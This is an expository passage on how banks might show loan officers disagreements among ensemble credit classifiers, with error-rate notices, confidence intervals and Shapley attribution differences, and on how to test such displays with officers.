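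A conflict notice needs the same kind of figure, and here the case is stronger. In the film-review experiment, an accurate notice would have stated that the model was wrong on 43% of the reviews when this group of workers disagreed with it and 20% when they agreed. In the used-car experiment, it would have stated that the system was wrong on 25% of the listings either way, so participants could disregard the agreement. Participants in neither experiment received such a notice. Lu and colleagues also recommend telling people when each adviser tends to be wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which estimates of correctness or uncertainty helped people choose which advice to follow.

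A particular pattern of votes may be too rare for a bank to estimate its repayment rate precisely. Suppose the bank's test data contain 90 borrowers whom the system would have rejected although only A voted to reject, and 47 of them (52%) repaid. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 63%. The report on application 4417 already gives the repayment rate for borrowers with similar combined scores as 69 of 140 (49%), so the new figure adds nothing. The bank can check in its past data, without testing any officers, whether the votes predict errors better than the margin does. If they don't, it should print only the figure for similar scores. Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of votes, but ten can produce 1,024, so a larger ensemble would have to group its decisions by the number of dissenters.

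Explaining the conflict means explaining why two classifiers gave different scores. If both use Shapley values with the same baseline applicant, and both give that applicant the same score, engineers only have to subtract one set of attributions from the other. For A and C, the difference in scores is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32, and it divides into

debts: 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30

late payments: 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02

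income: −0.05 − (−0.05) = 0

A rejects the loan and C accepts it, almost entirely because they treat the debts differently. This is not obvious from the reasons given for each classifier, since late payments are prominent in both. The report already shows the conflict over income, which concerns B. One added sentence would cover the rest: "A and C disagree mainly about the debts of 18,400 euros." The officer can then find out what kind of debts they are and whether the applicant is repaying them on time.

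This would give her something to check outside the system, which none of these experiments offered. Whether it would work is uncertain. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Reingold, Shen and Talati found that adding each model's attributions to a plain notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in particular. So an explanation of a conflict should probably be short and state a fact, without arguing for either side. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest letting the advisers debate first and then giving people a summary, but warn that this could filter out the disagreement people need to see.

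A bank testing these displays should give one group of officers only the combined verdict and its error rate. It should draw the cases at random from past decisions of the kind officers review, so that agreement among the classifiers is as informative in the test as it is at work. It should also count right and wrong decisions separately for unanimous and divided verdicts, because a display that helps officers with divided verdicts could make them careless with unanimous ones.
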